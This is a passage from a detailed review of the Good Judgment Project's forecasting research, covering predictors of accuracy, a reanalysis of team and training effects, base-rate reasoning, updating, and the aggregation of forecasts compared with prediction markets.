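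A regression discontinuity analysis, which compares people who narrowly cleared a cut-off with people who narrowly missed it, is a partial substitute. The two groups should be about equally skilled, so a large difference in their later scores probably comes from what happened to them afterwards. Researchers who applied this method to the project's data reported a specific effect of teamwork. But the method provides little evidence about people far from the cut-off, and where clearing it also brings a title, it cannot separate the effect of better teammates from that of greater motivation.

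*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". It finds support for four explanations that reinforce one another: ability and thinking style, task-specific skills, motivation, and a stimulating environment. This reading of the evidence is reasonable, although nobody knows how much each factor contributes. An organisation that hires people with good records but has them work alone, part-time and without recognition should not expect them to match the superforecasters' scores.

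Diligent updating probably does not fully explain the superforecasters' lead, because they were already well ahead in a question's first week, before they could have gained much from following it for months. They may still have revised their forecasts during that week, and they had better teammates to consult.

### Who forecasts well

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* examined which traits and habits go with accuracy. Mellers and colleagues studied 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. They excluded the superforecasters because their circumstances were so different, but including them did not change the results. Before each season, the volunteers took tests of reasoning, political knowledge and thinking style.

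In the table, a positive correlation means that people with more of the characteristic were more accurate. A correlation of 1 would mean that the characteristic predicted accuracy perfectly.

| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Abstract reasoning (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 |
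| Political knowledge (two tests) | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Probability training | 0.17 |
| Cognitive reflection | 0.15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 |
| Describing oneself as a fox | 0.09 |
| Number of questions answered | −0.07 |

Raven's matrices are puzzles in which people complete a pattern of shapes. The cognitive reflection test uses problems whose obvious answer is wrong. Actively open-minded thinking is a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view. It has a small correlation with accuracy, and when the project's researchers analyzed each of the four years separately, neither it nor a measure of perseverance significantly predicted accuracy.

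The weak result for foxes fits poorly with Tetlock's earlier theory. Among the experts he had studied, foxes had clearly beaten hedgehogs, but in the tournament their advantage was too small for the researchers to count as significant. However, the measures differed, since Tetlock had given his experts a full questionnaire on thinking style, while the tournament asked people a single question about which animal they resembled.

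The correlations for ability probably understate its importance in the general population, because the volunteers were all fairly able. They averaged 8.6 out of 12 on the short version of Raven's matrices, against 7.1 for first-year students at the University of Toronto, and did about as well as MIT students on cognitive reflection. More than 85% answered each numeracy question correctly, so that test could hardly distinguish between them. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) puts even the average superforecaster at only about the 80th percentile for IQ.

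The correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy also fell during the tournament, from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Practice may have helped weaker reasoners catch up, though the later questions may also have tested different things.

Frequent updating is the best single predictor in the table, but when Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, its effect disappeared while the others remained strong. People who updated often therefore did better because they replaced old forecasts as news came in, not because they judged questions better at first sight. This is useful to anyone who relies on their forecasts, but it is a different ability from predicting events further in advance.

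Mellers and colleagues then combined the measures. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, so they explained about 10% of the differences in accuracy between people. Training and teamwork explained about 12%, and updating and time spent about 29%. All seven measures together explained about 41%. The researchers warn that these figures would be lower for people whose data they had not used to fit the model.

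A short record of actual forecasts predicted later accuracy better than the psychological tests did. After the first 25 questions closed, of which the average person had answered 15, the researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The two groups' accuracy still differed by more than half a standard deviation over the remaining 174 questions. An organisation can therefore learn a good deal about its forecasters within a few months if it has enough questions that resolve quickly.

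Later research has tried to identify skilled forecasters sooner. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) found that intelligence was the trait that consistently predicted accuracy in two seasons of another large data set, and developed ways to estimate skill from past forecasts. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) built adaptive tests, which choose tasks to suit each forecaster's skill level, because it was unclear which cognitive tests an organisation should use and how many it needed.

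*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* makes the most ambitious claim. It describes a one-hour test that, according to an earlier version of the preprint, explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of 0.87. By comparison, tournament scores in one year correlated at 0.65 with scores in the next, so a whole year's record explained only 42% of the variance in the following year's scores. A one-hour test could do so much better only if the accuracy it predicts is measured with much less luck than a yearly tournament score, either because the researchers had more data on each person or because they adjusted for chance. The 75% is therefore not directly comparable with the tournament's figures.

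### The 2024 reanalysis

All these findings rely on scores that volunteers could influence by choosing which questions to answer and when. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) argued that these choices had distorted the experiments' results. They reanalysed the first two years of data with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and question difficulty together.

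In an ordinary exam, someone who gets 12 hard questions right may know more than someone who gets 15 easy ones right. Item response theory allows for this by treating each answer as the joint result of the person and the question. A common version of the model gives the probability that a person with ability θ answers a question correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates able people from less able ones. Take a person with an ability of 1 and questions for which a is 1. She has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. If a is 2, her chances are 88% and 12%. The statistician works backwards from many people's answers to the abilities and difficulties that fit them best.

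A forecaster gives a probability rather than a right or wrong answer, so the formula has to be adapted, but the reason for using it is the same. *An IRT forecasting model* points out that ordinary scoring rules take no account of a question's difficulty. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, had already applied such models to the tournament in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*.

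Hauenstein and colleagues added variables for influences other than ability. In the models that fitted best, the effects of teams and training on estimated ability shrank, largely disappeared or, in some cases, reversed. They also found that traits associated with strategic responding helped distinguish superforecasters from other people, which makes it hard to say why the superforecasters succeeded. Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, identifies the two strategies as choosing easier questions and waiting to forecast until an event is about to resolve.

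Timing affects scores because every group had much less error in a question's last week than in its first. Someone who waited until the last week would avoid the earlier, harder weeks, and could look much better than an equally skilled person who had started on the first day. That difference could easily exceed the effect of training. Comparing people on the same question does not remove this advantage, because they may have answered it at different times. Murmann and Beisemann make a related criticism, that the Brier scores used to identify the top 2% do not account for when forecasts were made.

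Volunteers also had a reason to be selective about which questions they answered. On the leaderboards, anyone who skipped a question received the average score of the others in the same experimental group, so answering was worthwhile only for those who expected to beat that average. The researchers removed these assigned scores from their analyses and standardised the rest within each question. This corrects for questions that are easy for everybody, but not for a specialist on Latin America who answers only questions about Latin America. Team members answered fewer questions than people working alone in both years, and trained people answered fewer in the first. In the third year, after the period that Hauenstein and colleagues studied, the course advised forecasters to select questions on which they had an advantage.

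Mellers and colleagues had controlled for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question in their original paper, and the effects of training and teamwork remained significant in both years. Teams also did better than people working alone when the researchers compared only forecasts from a question's first week, so late forecasting probably doesn't explain the whole team effect. Question selection could still have contributed, and Hauenstein and colleagues reached a different answer from the same data with a more elaborate model.

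Their model also has a weakness, because people chose their questions and when to forecast after the project had assigned them to groups. If training makes people return to a question more often and this improves their forecasts, an analysis that compares only trained and untrained people who returned equally often will miss that benefit. It can even make training look harmful, because an untrained person who returned as often as the trained ones was probably unusually keen. Random assignment gives good evidence that training and teamwork improved scores, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from greater ability.

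Mellers rejects the division. In her reply she calls the selection of questions and the timing of forecasts "not bugs but features", skills that an accurate forecaster must have. Her argument is persuasive for updating, since a forecaster's early errors still count in her average score after she revises a forecast. It is less so for joining a question late, which improves the score without giving anyone an earlier or better warning. Knowing which questions to avoid is valuable to an investor, who can decline to bet, but of little use to an analyst who must answer the question her superior asks.

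Such strategies are less likely to explain the superforecasters' second-year results than to explain the team and training effects. The superforecasters answered an average of 95 questions in a year when 114 closed, so they cannot have been very selective, and their lead was already large in the first week. The criticism applies more strongly to how the project chose them, since some may have earned their first-year scores partly through good timing or a good choice of questions.

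Mellers has proposed to settle the dispute through an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design together. The Mack Institute at the Wharton School lists the proposal among the research it has funded. Everyone would answer the same questions within the same period, and the researchers would again vary training and teamwork. If training and teamwork still help under those conditions, they improve people's judgement of the questions they are given. If the benefit disappears, the original gains came from choosing what to forecast and when, and an agency that sets its analysts' questions and deadlines should not expect them.

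## How forecasters start from a base rate and adjust it

Of the ten rules in the Good Judgment Project's course, using comparable cases went most clearly with accuracy, and Tetlock and Gardner built the working method in *Superforecasting* around it. Kokotajlo summarises the chapter that describes it. With the book's advice on updating added, the method has six steps:

1. Split the question into parts that are easier to estimate.
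2. Find a reference class for the question or for each part, and start from its base rate. This is the "outside view".
3. Adjust that number, cautiously, for the particulars of the case. This is the "inside view".
4. Look for reasons why the estimate may be wrong, including other people's estimates.
5. Repeat until more work changes little, then combine the results into one probability.
6. Revise it as news comes in and as the deadline approaches.

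The book calls the first step "Fermi-izing", after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who enjoyed roughly estimating quantities that seemed unknowable. Tetlock and Gardner's appendix, *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* (2015), gives the example of Peter Backus, a lonely man in London who estimated how many potential partners lived near him. He multiplied the city's population by seven guessed shares, such as the half who are women and the 5% he would find attractive, and got about 26. Because each step is written out, anyone can check the estimate. The appendix assumes a population of six million, but with the printed shares that gives about 20, and reaching 26 requires eight million.

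Splitting a question also keeps forecasters on the one they were asked. One tournament question was whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Kokotajlo warns against answering an easier question instead, such as whether Israel would have been willing to kill Arafat. A test could be positive because someone else had poisoned him, or negative because the polonium had decayed. Forecasters who list many routes to an event have to check the total of their probabilities, since experts in Tetlock's earlier research gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100% after picturing scenarios in detail.

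*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) quotes two answers from a later IARPA tournament that illustrate the second and third steps. The question was whether North Korea would launch a ballistic missile of medium or longer range between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster took the inside view and wrote that Kim Jong Un, when he feels ignored, "goes to great lengths to get the attention of everyone in the room". Another took the outside view and noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

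Only the second answer can be turned into a number. About five periods of the same length had passed since the end of 2017, all without a launch. A base rate of zero would be too confident, so a forecaster might use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary period with a launch and one without. That gives (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 14%. Including 2017 would raise the figure.

In the fourth step, forecasters argue against their own views. Someone who believes military threats never bring peace should consider that they might be wrong about Iran, and so should someone who believes concessions never work. Tetlock and Gardner want people on each side to list in advance the signs that would move them towards the other side's view. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that superforecasters' forums commonly have a "red team" to find arguments against the majority view.

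### Where the outside view comes from

The method is a response to experiments from the early 1970s. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people judge how likely something is by how well it fits their impression of the case, and give little weight to how common it is.

In the best-known experiment, participants read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer. One group was told that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that the pool had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the second group's odds for the same sketch should have been more than five times as high, but the two groups gave almost the same answers. When a sketch fitted both professions equally well, both groups said about 50%, although the right answers were 30% and 70%. This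 mistake is known as base-rate neglect. Political forecasters make it when a leader seems about to lose power and they don't ask how often leaders in that position survive.

The order of the steps matters because people who start from a number and adjust it usually adjust too little. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes this tendency, called anchoring. A forecaster who starts from a vivid impression will therefore stay too close to it. Starting from a base rate at least keeps the forecast close to a relevant number.

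Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a correction for predictions of quantities. The forecaster takes the average of the reference class and moves towards her own impression only as far as such impressions have proved reliable:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (impression − class average),

where r is the correlation between past impressions and outcomes. If similar projects took 12 months on average, a manager expects six and r is 0.5, the corrected estimate is nine months. If her impressions have never been any guide, r is zero and the estimate stays at 12.

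### A worked example

In an invented example, a forecaster wants the probability that a prime minister will fall within six months. Heads of similar coalition governments fall in 10% of six-month periods. Then the finance minister resigns. In past cases, she finds, finance ministers resigned before 30% of falls and in 10% of the periods that leaders survived. A resignation is therefore three times as likely if the prime minister is going to fall as if he is going to survive.

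Out of 100 such leaders, ten fall and 90 survive. Three of the ten who fall lose their finance minister beforehand, and nine of the 90 who survive also lose theirs. Of the 12 leaders whose finance minister resigns, three fall, so the probability is 25%. The calculation is quicker in odds. The base rate of 10% is odds of 1:9, and a resignation is three times as common among leaders who fall (30%) as among those who survive (10%), so multiplying the odds by three gives 1:3, which is 25%.

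Three months pass and nothing else happens. If she leaves her forecast at 25%, she implies that the prime minister is as likely to fall in three months as he previously was in six. The simplest correction assumes a constant hazard, meaning that a leader who is still in office has the same chance of falling each day. He had a 75% chance of surviving six months, so his chance of surviving any three months is √0.75, or about 87%, and his chance of falling in the remaining three is about 13%.

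The hazard isn't constant in every case. If the main danger is a budget vote in the fifth month, three quiet months are almost no evidence and the forecast should stay near 25%. If such resignations bring governments down within weeks or not at all, the extra danger has passed and the forecast should drop towards 5%, the figure the original 10% implies for three months.

If the prime minister survives, a forecast left at 25% scores an average of 0.125 on the 0–2 scale. Lowering it steadily, as a constant hazard requires, improves the average to about 0.045. Adjustments like this were often useful in the tournament. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) report in *Small steps to accuracy* that timing mattered to 92% of the questions they could classify, and that 77% ended with the status quo intact. However, the adjustment worsens the score when the event happens shortly before the deadline.

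### When two reference classes disagree

Suppose the country is also in a debt crisis, and 20% of heads of government in debt crises fall within six months. This class is as defensible as the first. Repeating the calculation with both gives:

| | Coalition governments | Governments in a debt crisis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for six months | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| After the resignation | 25% | 43% | 34% |
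| After three quiet months | 13% | 24% | 19% |

After the resignation, the choice of reference class changes the forecast by 18 percentage points, more than the resignation added to the coalition figure. No formal rule identifies the right class, as the philosophers' dispute showed. According to Kokotajlo, superforecasters often combine forecasts from several classes.

Averaging the two forecasts is a sensible default because the Brier score penalizes large errors disproportionately. On the 0–1 scale, the average forecast scores better than the mean of the two separate scores by the square of half the gap between the forecasts. Here that is 0.09², or about 0.008, whether or not the prime minister falls. One of the two forecasts may still score better than the average, but the forecaster doesn't know in advance which one.

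Before averaging, she should check whether the news is equally strong evidence in both classes. Finance ministers may resign more often in debt crises even when the leader survives. If they resign before 30% of falls and in 20% of the periods that leaders survive, a resignation is only 1.5 times as likely before a fall as otherwise. Odds of 1:4 then become 3:8, or 27%, and most of the disagreement with the coalition figure disappears. Using a ratio of three for both classes would have counted the crisis twice, once in the base rate and again in the news.

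### Evidence from written explanations

Karvetski and colleagues consider the project's tick-box evidence on comparable cases "far from decisive", because people are poor at reporting how they reached a judgement. They instead measured how forecasters used comparable cases from the text of their explanations. For each of 100 questions from the 2019 tournament, they picked one explanation that used a reference class and one that did not, and trained a computer model to tell them apart. The most useful words included "year", "last", "average" and "between". The model's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.52.

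They then compared these scores with accuracy. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 paid online workers in the 2019 tournament and 0.32 in four years of data from the Good Judgment Project. In the project's last year, the only one with tick boxes, the correlation with accuracy was 0.33 for the model's scores and 0.15 for the boxes.

Explanations that weighed opposing considerations, with more "howevers" than "moreovers", also correlated with accuracy (0.20 in 2019 and 0.28 in the project's data). This gives the fourth step some separate support.

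Differences in question difficulty are unlikely to explain these results, because the researchers compared each forecast with others on the same question. Kokotajlo had worried that reference classes may only look helpful because questions that have a good one are easier. But other explanations remain. The model detects words about the past and about quantities, which a diligent forecaster may use for many reasons. Longer explanations also scored higher on the model, although length alone predicted accuracy less well. The figure of 0.32 also pools people who worked alone with team members and superforecasters, who wrote more and had better working conditions. Even if none of this affected the result, a figure of 0.32 would account for only about 10% of the differences in accuracy.

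Randomly assigning forecasters to training and teams provides a little evidence that using reference classes improves accuracy. Training and teamwork both raised accuracy, and Karvetski and colleagues found that they also made people more likely to use reference classes. But after adjusting for the length of the explanations, each raised the model's score for reference-class use by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training also covered several other things in the same hour, any of which may have raised accuracy.

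Tetlock's earlier study is better evidence that base rates are valuable. Simple rules that extended each country's recent past beat the experts, and intelligence or hard work can't explain a rule's success. Adjusting the base rate may still help, since the superforecasters were free to adjust theirs and did very well.

### Small and frequent updates

Atanasov and colleagues studied how 515 people who worked alone changed their forecasts on 481 tournament questions. The average person made two forecasts per question, and a typical change was 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time.

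The researchers measured each person's habits on a random half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half, to avoid using the same data twice. The table splits people at the median size and the median frequency of their updates. Scores are on the 0–2 scale.

| Updates | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.29 | 0.002 | 0.29 |
| Large and frequent | 0.37 | 0.014 | 0.22 |
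| Small and infrequent | 0.39 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.43 | 0.023 | 0.17 |

Small changes and frequent updates are linked to accuracy for different reasons. People who made small changes had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started no better than others, as Mellers and colleagues had also found, but their final forecasts were much better. They also read more of the news stories linked on the site and knew more about politics, whereas people who made small changes did better on tests of reasoning.

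Small steps are mainly a sign that a forecaster started with a good estimate, so telling forecasters to move in smaller steps would be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues tested the effect of step size by recalculating everyone's last forecasts with all their changes made smaller or larger. Shrinking the changes by up to 30% made scores as much as 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved scores by only 0.3%.

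In another of their tests, forecasts moved around too much, which seems to contradict the finding that final forecasts had, if anything, moved too little. If a forecaster is coherent, the squares of all her changes, including the final move to 0 or 1 when the question closes, should on average add up to p(1 − p), where p is her first forecast. For a first forecast of 25%, that is 0.19. People who made large changes exceeded this standard by 0.074 on average, and those who made small changes by only 0.006. Both findings can be true if people swing back and forth before their final forecasts, or if they start out too confident and then have to move a long way.

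Training again provides some experimental evidence. Trained forecasters changed their forecasts by 19 points on average and untrained ones by 22, although the training included no advice to make small changes. The researchers estimate that smaller changes account for 29% of training's effect on accuracy, with an uncertainty range of 9% to 55%. They suggest that people who had learned to start from base rates gave less weight to each new story. That is plausible, but the project randomly assigned only the training, not the size of the changes, so the 29% estimate assumes that nothing else links small changes to accuracy.

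The link between small updates and accuracy is also weaker where it would be most useful. Small updates clearly went with accuracy on questions where timing mattered and nothing changed. On the other questions, which include most of those where something did happen, the association was about a third as strong, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. Only 165 people had answered enough of these other questions, so the test was weak. Still, a forecaster who starts with a low probability and gradually lowers it will make small changes and score well whenever nothing happens, which was the usual outcome.

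Atanasov and colleagues expect updating in small steps to help less in fields where single events are decisive, such as sport and clinical trials. They also discuss research in which experts adjusted the forecasts of statistical models. Large adjustments improved the forecasts, but small ones made them worse, perhaps because experts made the small ones mainly to show that they were paying attention.

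### Where the method goes wrong

A forecaster used to small steps may move too little when decisive news arrives. Suppose the prime minister's largest coalition partner leaves the government, and such news is 60 times as likely before a fall as otherwise. Odds of 1:9 become 60:9, so the forecast should jump from 10% to 87%. Someone who habitually moves by five points would go to 15%. Tetlock and Gardner describe superforecasters as people who usually make small changes but know how to make large ones. Underreaction was common among ordinary forecasters, 65% of whom would have had better final scores if they had made larger changes. Forecasters who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate than others.

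Vivid news causes the opposite error. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes a habit called availability, in which people judge how plausible a development is by how easily they can think of examples. People easily remember mass protests that brought down governments. If such protests precede 60% of falls but also occur in 40% of the periods that leaders survive, they are 1.5 times as likely before a fall and should raise a 10% forecast only to 14%. A forecaster who remembers only the falls may raise it to 60%. Such ratios are often hard to judge. Tetlock and Gardner ask whether an article critical of North Korea in China's official press would signal a change of policy or just an editor's lapse.

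Other questions have no good reference class, but Tetlock and Gardner argue that uniqueness is a matter of degree, and that superforecasters found comparable cases even for the hunt for the Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony. They also advise forecasters not to attempt some questions. In March 2015, they wrote that it was pointless to forecast the winner of the 2028 US presidential election, but possible to narrow the 2016 field to a few plausible contenders. Few such lists would have included Donald Trump, who entered the race three months later and won the election.

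Appeals to the outside view can make an argument harder to settle when people disagree about which cases are similar. Kokotajlo quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls this "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own class and neither has a neutral way to choose. Yudkowsky concludes that forecasters then have to reason about causes, because they need some theory of what produces the event to know which similarities matter. A superforecaster whom Kokotajlo interviewed made a similar distinction, guessing that further falls in the price of solar panels would be fairly easy to forecast and the appearance of new technologies very difficult. Forecasters can extend the long record of solar panel prices, but they have no such record for a technology that does not yet exist.

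## Combining many forecasts into one

Forecasters who start from different reference classes and read different news will disagree, and often nobody can tell in advance who is right. Tournament organisers can combine their forecasts instead of choosing between them. IARPA scored only each team's combined forecast. The Good Judgment Project attributed more of its lead to its method of combining forecasts than to recruitment, training or teamwork.

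### Why averages are accurate

Averaging forecasts works because people's errors partly cancel out. In this invented example, three people forecast three events. The "best estimate" is the probability justified by all the available evidence, which nobody knows in practice.

| Event | Best estimate | Ana | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 23% | 32% | 35% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 60% |
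| C | 80% | 75% | 65% | 94% | 78% |

Carla beats the average on event A. But over all three events, errors add 0.010 to Carla's expected Brier score on the 0–1 scale, 0.018 to Ana's and 0.022 to Ben's, compared with only 0.001 to the average's. Each forecaster is too high on some events and too low on others, and the three rarely all err in the same direction.

If errors are independent and similar in size, averaging n forecasts divides the typical error by √n. A typical error of 20 percentage points falls to 10 with four forecasters and to 2 with a hundred. Averaging does not reduce errors that everyone shares. If half of each person's squared error comes from a misleading poll that everyone has read, the average of a thousand forecasts will still typically be off by about 14 points.

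Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few forecasters. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) drew random crowds of 5 to 75 untrained forecasters from the tournament data and found that larger crowds improved the average only slightly. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern among the superforecasters. In the fourth year, the plain average of all ten superforecaster teams scored 0.166 on the 0–2 scale, and the average of two teams scored about 0.176.

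### The project's recipe

The Good Judgment Project improved on the plain average in four steps. It used the settings below for ordinary teams in the fourth year.

1. Keep only recent forecasts, in this case the newest 20% on each question. Older ones may come from people who have stopped following the news.
2. Give more weight to people who have been accurate in the past and who update often. The most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. Time spent on the site and scores on the intelligence and political knowledge tests also raised a person's weight, but mattered less.
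3. Take the weighted average.
4. Extremize it, which means moving it further from 50%.

The project chose these settings using questions from earlier years, so it could not fit them to the outcomes it was trying to predict. For the last step it used the formula

extremized forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where p is the average and a sets the strength of the adjustment. If a is 1, nothing changes. Values above 1 push the forecast towards 0% or 100%, and values below 1 pull it back towards 50%.

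Suppose four people have answered the Berlusconi question. One said 30% two months ago and has not updated it since. The others recently said 55%, 65% and 80%, and the person who said 80% has a good enough record to count double. The plain average is 57.5%. Dropping the old forecast and counting the 80% twice gives (55 + 65 + 2 × 80)/4 = 70%. With a = 2, that 70% becomes 0.70²/(0.70² + 0.30²), or about 84%.

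Because Berlusconi left, the recipe would have scored 0.05 on the 0–2 scale, against 0.36 for the plain average. If he had stayed, it would have scored 1.43, against 0.66. Extremizing therefore improves the expected score only if the crowd is right more often than its average implies. For example, moving from 70% to 84% helps if such events happen more than about 77% of the time.

### Why the average is too cautious

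*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why this was usually true in the tournament. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the evidence justifies 95%, a forecaster can be too high by at most 5 points but too low by as much as 95, so errors pull the average towards 50%.

The median, the middle forecast, doesn't have this problem. Another solution is to average on a scale with no upper or lower limit. Satopää, Baron and colleagues did this in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (2014) by converting each probability to the logarithm of its odds, averaging the logarithms and converting the result back. Forecasts of 90% and 99% then combine to about 97%, rather than the simple average of 94.5%. Forecasts of 0% or 100% have infinite log odds, so anyone using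 this method must first change them to, say, 1% or 99%.

Baron and colleagues were puzzled to find that extremizing improved the median as well. They concluded that the forecasts are also too cautious because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Suppose two people start from 50%, and each learns a different, independent fact that moves the odds to 7:3. Each correctly says 70%. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds, get 49:9 and say 84%. The average of the two forecasts is only 70%, but extremizing it with a = 2 gives the same 84%. With three people and three such facts, a should be 3 and the answer is 93%.

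Each person in this example is right to say 70%, because each knows only one fact. The average of 70% is too cautious for the group, which together knows two facts. If both people had learned the same fact, 70% would be right for the group too, and extremizing would count that fact twice.

Baron and colleagues tested the idea on 80 yes-or-no questions from the tournament's first year. They compared forecasters who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question with those who did not, and looked for the value of *a* that gave each group the best score.

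| Forecasts combined | Best a | 70% becomes | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, mean | 2.43 | 89% | 21% |
| Experts, median | 1.78 | 82% | 9% |
| Others, mean | 3.08 | 93% | 29% |
| Others, median | 2.34 | 88% | 17% |

The pattern fits both explanations. Medians need less extremizing than means because the ends of the scale do not distort them. Experts need less than others, presumably because each already has more of the evidence. The improvements are somewhat overstated because Baron and colleagues chose the value of a and measured its benefit on the same questions. They also left out one question that they considered misleading, on which the average was on the wrong side of 50%, and extremizing makes the score worse on such questions.

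Teams that share information also need less extremizing, because each member's forecast already reflects much of what the others know. In the fourth year, the project set a to 1.5 for ordinary teams, which turns 70% into 78%, and to 1.32 for superforecaster teams, which turns 70% into 75%. These values can't be compared directly with the first year's, because the project had already dropped old forecasts and given more weight to the best forecasters.

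### How extremizing can backfire

The formula pushes every forecast away from 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that the forecast should instead move away from the prior probability, the one people would have given before they learned their separate facts, which is often not 50%. Suppose that the base rate of an event is 10%, and that two forecasters have each learned an independent fact that raises their forecast to 30%. Each fact multiplies the odds by almost four, so together they justify about 62%. The formula with a = 2 lowers the average of 30% to 16% because 30% is below 50%, even though both forecasters found evidence for the event.

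Extremizing also reduces accuracy when forecasters are already overconfident. Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best a was below 1, presumably for this reason.

Someone also has to choose the value of a. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives this choice as a reason to be sceptical of extremizing, since a value that suited one set of questions may not suit the next. In the tournament, a moderate value carried over fairly well. A value of 1.32 had worked best on one market's prices in the third year. Applying it to the superforecasters' market in the fourth year improved that market's score from 0.173 to 0.161 on the 0–2 scale. The best value in hindsight, 1.75, would have scored 0.158. However, the tournament had similar questions and forecasters each year. An organisation with a few dozen past questions on a different subject has much less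 evidence for choosing a value, so one close to 1 would be safer.

### Averages against prediction markets

Prediction markets combine forecasts without a formula. Traders who have news that the price does not yet reflect can profit by acting on it quickly, and those who have been right before have more money to bet. Markets therefore give more weight to recent information and to traders with good records. Tetlock said in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* that, according to the theory, markets should "always win".

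*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) reports that over two seasons the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade on a prediction market or to state probabilities, either alone or in teams. The traders competed on earnings and the others on Brier scores. Over 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the stated probabilities in both seasons. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then recalibrated the result, the teams' forecasts were more accurate than the market's prices. The teams' lead was largest at the start of long questions.

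In this experiment, the market and the polls used different people, who had seen different information. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, used the same people for both. In the tournament's third year, 535 traders had to state their probability for an event each time they placed an order. The researchers then compared the market's prices with the traders' combined probabilities on 113 yes-or-no questions. They combined the probabilities using settings from an earlier year.

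| Method | Brier score (0–2 scale) |
|---|---|
| Plain average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Newest 20% only | 0.249 |
| Also weighted by past accuracy and updating | 0.217 |
| Also extremized with a = 2 | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of market price and full recipe | 0.210 |

How asking people compared with using a market depended on how their forecasts were combined. The plain average scored much worse than the market, while the full recipe scored slightly better, although chance could explain that small lead. Averaging the market price with the recipe's forecast was significantly more accurate than the price alone and beat it on 85% of the questions, so the stated probabilities contained information that the price did not.

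The market may still have been necessary. The traders could see the current price and other people's offers when they stated their probabilities, so their answers probably reflected some of the information in the market. Dana and colleagues show that asking traders for probabilities adds information to a market, but the randomised experiment is better evidence that teams can do without one.

Timing mattered in both studies. Dana and colleagues' full method was more accurate than the market in the first half of the time a question was open, scoring 0.232 to the market's 0.271. In the second half, the market was slightly ahead, at 0.185 to 0.191. The market may have done worse early on because traders were reluctant to tie up their money for months, but the researchers could not confirm this or any other explanation.

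Extremizing contributed only 0.007 of the total improvement of 0.073 in the table. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large gains that Baron and colleagues found, because Dana and colleagues extremized last, after the other steps had already removed much of the excess caution. Satopää and colleagues tried the steps separately and together, and found that recalibration alone, which includes extremizing, did about as well as the full combination. The steps' effects partly overlap, so the benefit of each depends on which ones come before it.

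The type of market also made a difference. The markets in both studies were auctions in which a trader could buy only if someone else was willing to sell. In the third year, the project also ran a market in which traders dealt with a computer program that always quoted a price. The program set the price of a "yes" contract at

$100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders have bought, and b determines how slowly the price moves. The project set b to 250, so buying 100 "yes" shares in a new market raised the price from $50 to about $60. (The money was not real.) The project assigned traders to the two markets at random. On 147 questions, the market with automatic prices scored 0.211 and the auction 0.245. The auction did worst on questions that attracted few traders, where a person with news might find nobody to trade with.

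In the fourth year, the project compared this better market with team forecasts on 136 questions, using both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. Scores are again on the 0–2 scale.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Teams, plain average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Teams, full recipe | 0.203 | 0.156 |
| Market with automatic prices | 0.215 | 0.173 |

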